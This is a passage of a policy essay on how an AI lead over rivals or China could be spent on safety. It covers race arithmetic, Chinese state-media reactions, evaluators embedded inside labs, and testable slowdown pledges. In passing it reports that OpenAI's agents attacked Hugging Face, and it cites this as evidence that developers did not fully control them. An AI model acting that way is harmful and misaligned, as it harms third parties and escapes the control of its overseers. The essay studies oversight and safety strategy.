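months together. With a national lead of eight months, a government that wants to keep six leaves them two, no more than A could have spent alone. If it wants to keep all eight, a law gives them nothing. The larger buffer therefore exists only if the government agrees that part of the lead is for safety. Congress could fix that part in advance, but it would probably come under pressure to change the rule whenever a new Chinese model appeared.

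In practice, the administration has been willing to give up some of the lead for other reasons. NDTV reports that the administration kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, and that it held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that had systematically distilled American models. One reason is that China can restrict exports of rare earths, which America needs for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Beijing avoided the H200 in order to develop its own chips.

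The administration has accepted some forms of restraint. In September it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Neither measure uses up much of the lead, which may be why the administration could accept them.

### How the plan looks from China

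When a reporter asked about the calls to slow down, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests (translated from 聯合新聞網). He did not say whether China would slow down.

The state-run *Global Times* was blunter and called Amodei's essay a Cold War script. The Hong Kong newspaper am730's *Anthropic CEO呼籲控制AI發展速度 官媒：實質是對華「冷戰劇本」* summarises the main charge, that Amodei wants to widen the technological gap and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times* in English as saying the aim is to curb China "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

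The charge is partly fair. Anthropic's May paper says that America has the best prospects of engaging China on safety when its lead is large, and Aschenbrenner would also have America negotiate from a position of strength. The *Global Times* acknowledges that rapid progress has brought real risks of losing control of AI, but argues that excluding China would increase those risks and make controlling the pace meaningless. In the example, A and B do gain something without C, but only for eight months.

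Hu believes Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the danger, but thinks he also wants to use the slowdown to contain Chinese AI, which is cheap and already widely used. Hu writes that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, "not geopolitics in AI". Hu is a nationalist commentator who admits he isn't an AI expert, so his view is better evidence of how the plan looks to part of the Chinese public than of what the government would accept.

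Their suspicion matters because C decides how to respond to A and B. If A and B slow down while their government cuts off C's chips, C may conclude that the pause is a trick, or that it has one chance to catch up before the gap becomes permanent. It could speed up, retaliate with rare earths or, if it feared military defeat, sabotage data centres. The figure of eight months depends on C carrying on as before, and a policy designed to widen the lead makes that less likely.

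The New Indian Express connects this to Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The newspaper says this dangerous situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. It notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

Chips still matter in other race models. In Stafford and colleagues' work, a laggard with little chance of winning often holds back, so a large enough gap could make C give up. The problem is the period before then, when C can see the gap growing but still has a chance. Sharing information about incidents would help during that period whether or not the controls work, and it would reduce A and B's lead very little.

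Checking compliance is much harder abroad than at home. Amodei cites the SALT arms talks as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside A and B can see what the data centres are doing, and China would have to admit similar inspectors before A could rely on C's restraint as much as on B's. The difficulty of checking is a good reason to begin with the lower steps on Amodei's ladder, where a hidden breach would do less harm.

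### What the lead is a lead in

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a small advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy, minerals, engineers and alliances also matter.

For a safety buffer, only the lead in the critical capability matters, not who has more robots or power stations.

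How much of its lead a country can give up depends a great deal on Bauschard's other factors. Alexander expects China to do best in applications, such as putting slightly weaker AI into factories and drones, and Anthropic likewise writes in its paper that faster adoption could make up for less intelligent models. If they are right, a few months' lead in models adds less to national power than Trump suggested, and a country loses less by using that time for safety. Parrack would reply that America could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China if their models were equally good. That makes the loss from giving up the model lead seem smaller still, as long as America keeps its chips and uses them.

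Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors. A government that refuses to use any of its lead for safety has to make that assumption. The July attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt it, since OpenAI did not fully control its own agents, which were far less capable than the systems both countries are racing to build.

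## Whether trying to gain a lead makes the race worse

A long lead gives a developer more time for safety, but some ways of gaining one leave everybody with less time overall. So a company or government can accept the margin argument without concluding that it should get as far ahead as it can.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, thinks the size of a lead is a poor variable for forecasts or strategy because its effect depends on where the lead came from. If the other developers slow down, the leader gains a margin and dangerous AI comes no sooner. He thinks it is also good, on the face of it, for the leader to speed up, as long as it understands the risk and will stop in time. But its rivals may then speed up too, either by copying what works or by hurrying to gain some influence over the leader.

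### Two routes to a six-month lead

Suppose the leader is 24 months from the critical capability and its rival is 26 months away, so the lead is two months. The lead grows to six months if something slows the rival to 30 months, or if the leader speeds up to 20. A leader that then uses all six months for safety work finishes in month 30 if the rival slowed down, but in month 26 if the leader sped up, which leaves the world four months less time.

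| What changes | Leader could finish | Rival finishes | Lead | Leader finishes if it uses its whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2 months | Month 26 |
| Rival slows down | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | Month 30 |
| Leader speeds up | Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 months | Month 26 |
| Leader speeds up, rival responds by 3 months | Month 20 | Month 23 | 3 months | Month 23 |
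| Leader speeds up, rival responds by 4 months | Month 20 | Month 22 | 2 months | Month 22 |

A leader that uses its whole lead for safety finishes when its rival does, however fast it could have gone. If the rival doesn't react, speeding up therefore leaves the finish date unchanged and gives the leader six months with a nearly finished system instead of two. But if the leader doesn't wait, speeding up brings the dangerous system forward from month 24 to month 20.

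The rival can cancel the benefit by speeding up. If it speeds up by three months, the leader gains one month of late safety work, but the critical capability arrives three months earlier. If it speeds up by four months, the lead returns to two months and everyone has lost four months.

More generally, if the leader speeds up by g months and the rival makes up a fraction f of that, the leader gives up g early months and gains (1 − f)g late ones. That is worthwhile only if a month near the end is worth more than

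1 / (1 − f)

early months. If the rival makes up half of the gain, a late month has to be worth more than two early ones, and if it makes up three-quarters, more than four. Amodei, who compared early alignment work to studying psychology with bacteria, would probably accept either ratio. Someone who thinks safety depends on years of basic research would accept neither.

Nobody has measured f. Google announced Bard ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Rivals do respond, then, although some of them would have built these products anyway. A rival might instead give up, as laggards do in some race models. Stein-Perlman doubts those models apply, because they assume every developer is fully aware of the risk of misalignment.

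Slowing a rival can also provoke it, and Chinese state media have already described Amodei's pacing plan as an attempt to hold China back. But in the example, a rival that recovers half of what it lost still finishes in month 28, two months later than if nobody had slowed it. The world would have less time only if the rival exceeded its original pace.

Companies have few ways to slow a rival down. In an October 2026 post that thezvi reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China and works to stop distillation, but neither measure affects OpenAI or Google. Hiring a rival's researchers or buying scarce chips slows the rival but also speeds up the leader. Most of what a company does to stay ahead only makes it faster. Anthropic, for example, has its own chip design team and deals for $500 billion of computing power, both of which Amodei calls ordinary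 business.

Some people defend speeding up by arguing that AI developed earlier has fewer chips to run on, so later progress is more gradual and researchers have longer to study each generation. But the success of ChatGPT also brought much new investment in chips, which has the opposite effect. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Leading by example

In his November essay, Amodei says that by a "race to the top" he means getting other companies to adopt Anthropic's precautions, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. So his case for staying near the front doesn't rest mainly on having time to pause. His main example is hiring. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

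He says this works to some extent for any company, but better for the leading one, which can pull others up with more force. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

A month earlier he had made the advantage sound larger. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, had listed conduct that he thought was at odds with Anthropic's stated concern for safety, including the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded in reply that Anthropic could have handled this better, but wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. The two statements are compatible, since a company can be at the frontier without being first, but only the need to be first would justify trying to overtake a rival that is just ahead.

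Mowshowitz replies that racing to build superintelligence leads others to race to build it too, even if some of them also copy Anthropic's precautions. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks those precautions are still woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can race to the top from second place or while tied for first.

The best examples of such influence support Mowshowitz. Anthropic adopted a safety framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of any Anthropic model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own within months. When Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, its best model was two points behind OpenAI's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Alberto, Altman soon announced that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. But Anthropic was a serious competitor both times, so these examples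 don't show that rivals would copy a company that was a year behind.

Even in second place, a careful company can make the race worse by limiting the leader's safety buffer. If it is two months behind, the leader's buffer is at most two months. If it dropped back to six months behind, and nobody else was closer, the leader would have four more months for safety. OpenAI's Charter promises roughly this kind of help to a careful leader. Such help makes sense only if the leader would use the extra months for safety, and a company founded because its rivals weren't careful enough is unlikely to believe they would.

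The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, asks why an intelligence explosion would make everyone safer if it began at Anthropic. She quotes the company's view that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. This fear is reasonable, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it to justify going faster. If both companies in the example reason this way and each speeds up by four months, they finish in months 20 and 22, and the lead is still two months.

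### Promising to slow down later

The case for speeding up depends on the leader slowing down later to do safety work. But if a month of safety work is more useful the closer the system is to the critical capability, the leader will always have a reason to wait another month. Until the system is close to that capability, a company that sincerely plans to use its lead for safety behaves exactly like one that never will.

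The lead may be gone by then. If a leader has an even chance of losing first place in any three months, which is roughly the recent rate, it has a 1 in 16 chance of staying first for a year. If it had to stay first all year to use its lead, a month of safety work a year from now would have to be worth 16 times as much as a month today to justify waiting. The real odds are better because a company can regain first place, though that usually means speeding up again.

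A company can also say that it used its lead when outsiders had no way of knowing it had one. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, and probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, this is the clearest case yet of a company using a lead for safety. But outsiders didn't know in February that the lead existed, and OpenAI was first on the public index for at least some of those four months. Anthropic held back a product rather than its research, so it is unclear how much of its capability lead it gave up.

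The delay to Anthropic's next model is no easier to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Some research continues, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller-scale work will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all.

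The one good piece of outside evidence comes from Tech Trenches, which found that Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it was delaying this kind of training by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, and Anthropic evidently chose it before selling shares to the public. It also listed the delay among the risks to its business, which suggests it expected some harm.

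A rival or regulator can also judge Anthropic by its past conduct, which is mixed. It has given up revenue for safety several times. But when it dropped its earlier promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (interview quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*), as they have been for most of the past three years.

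In his review of the policy, thezvi cites a test from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, under which Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company doesn't meet the rules it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is in the lead. Amodei's November essay allows a similar test. His proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in research, while Anthropic's own trial rule is 14 days. A rule burdens a company more when it binds only that company. Still, if a company just ahead of its rivals can wait only two weeks, it may not be able to wait much longer later.

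### What would make the promise testable

A testable promise would state how large a lead triggers a delay, how long the delay will last, and who decides. Anthropic's current wording refers to a "significant lead" and leaves all three to the company. Anthropic could instead promise to delay its next training run by two months whenever an outside judge finds it at least four months ahead of every rival. A leader might try to avoid the delay by keeping its lead just under four months. To do that, it would have to either slow down, which would not harm safety, or help its rivals catch up, which might.

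The judge would need to see unreleased models. A promise based on public scores would have required a delay when Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November 2026, even though OpenAI was about to release a new flagship. A judge with access to both companies would have known about the upcoming release.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure that companies could apply to unreleased models. He acknowledged that OpenAI's published figures show competitors more clearly where it stands. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but notes that the measure covers only pretraining. OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from training after pretraining. A company could therefore have been a year ahead in reasoning models and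 still looked level with its rivals on this measure.

The figures also come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, so they can't be compared directly with another company's results on different data, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains. An outside body could make the results comparable by running every company's models on the same secret text, but it would still have to combine perplexity with tests of finished models.

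Embedded evaluators are the most likely judges. Under Amodei's plan, they would have desks, badges and company computers, talk to staff directly, and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls this a serious measure but says that letting others check what Anthropic does isn't the same as slowing down. That is true, but without such checks nobody could hold the company to a promise to slow down.

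METR has shown that outsiders can measure a company's internal pace. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has reached the research threshold in its own promise, but it is close enough to the threshold that someone other than Anthropic should decide whether the company has reached it.

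An evaluator inside only one company can't measure its lead, because the lead also depends on its rivals' progress. The same evaluator would have to work in all the leading companies. This is plausible, since METR has reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluator could publish only whether the leader was more than four months ahead, without revealing how any company's models work.

Evaluators may hesitate to give a company bad news if they depend on it for access. In *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host reports hearing from auditors over the years that their main concern has to be getting invited back. Mowshowitz is more hopeful. He thinks users would expose a false report about a model's honesty within 48 hours, and that METR is now too prominent for a company to blacklist without serious consequences. His point about users holds for released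 models, but users can't check an estimate of how far ahead an unreleased model is. For such estimates, it would be safer if someone other than the company chose and paid the evaluators.

### When other things predict better than the margin

The margin is one of several things that might determine how much safety work a developer does before reaching the critical capability. Total time, the leader's understanding of the risk, and agreement among rivals are each better predictors than the margin in some circumstances.

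Total time should predict safety better than the leader's margin when safety work takes years, when adding researchers doesn't speed it up much, or when people outside the leading company do most of it. In those cases, a world with ten years left and a tied race has better prospects than one with two years left and a leader six months ahead. The margin is the better predictor if useful safety work requires studying near-critical systems, because little of it can be done in the earlier years. Total time can also be misleading if a compute overhang builds up during a slowdown and shortens the last stage, when time is most useful.

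How much of its lead a developer will give up for safety work depends on how well it understands the risk. A developer that is 12 months ahead but willing to give up only a tenth of its lead does 1.2 months of extra safety work, while one that is three months ahead and willing to give up four-fifths does 2.4 months. So far, developers' understanding of the risk has predicted their behavior better than the size of their lead has. When OpenAI was comfortably ahead with GPT-4, it didn't give its safety team the computing power it had promised. In 2026, with Anthropic close behind, it stopped some of its most important training after its agents attacked Hugging Face and its leaders saw what their systems could do. This is only one company, and lawsuits and public anger also gave it reasons to stop.

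A developer's understanding of the risks predicts its behavior less well when it has no room to act on its worries. The researchers and executives of two tied companies may all be frightened and still carry on, because each company expects the other to. If the safety work takes six months, the margin between the companies predicts what they will do better than their opinions do, unless they can reach an agreement.

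A binding agreement makes the margin between its members nearly irrelevant. Pachocki wants developers to set common limits on capability and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Suppose the leader reaches such a limit in month 20, its rival reaches it in month 22, and the milestone comes in month 26. The leader waits six months, the rival waits four, and both resume from the same level of capability. Their combined wait would still be ten months if the leader had been one month ahead or five, as long as the average of their two arrival dates was the same.

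The leader gives up the most under such a limit, so it has the most reason to refuse or to ask for a higher one. Altman backed the proposal the same day, and after Amodei's essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability. But Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, as *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) notes. No other company had agreed to anything when he published. Until there is a specific numerical limit, companies can support the idea and keep racing.

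An agreement also fails as a predictor if a developer outside it is close enough to overtake the members, or if the members can't check on one another. Kokotajlo's *AI 2040* plan tries to address both problems by having the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other. Without a measure like this, the members can safely wait only as long as their lead over the nearest outsider lasts.
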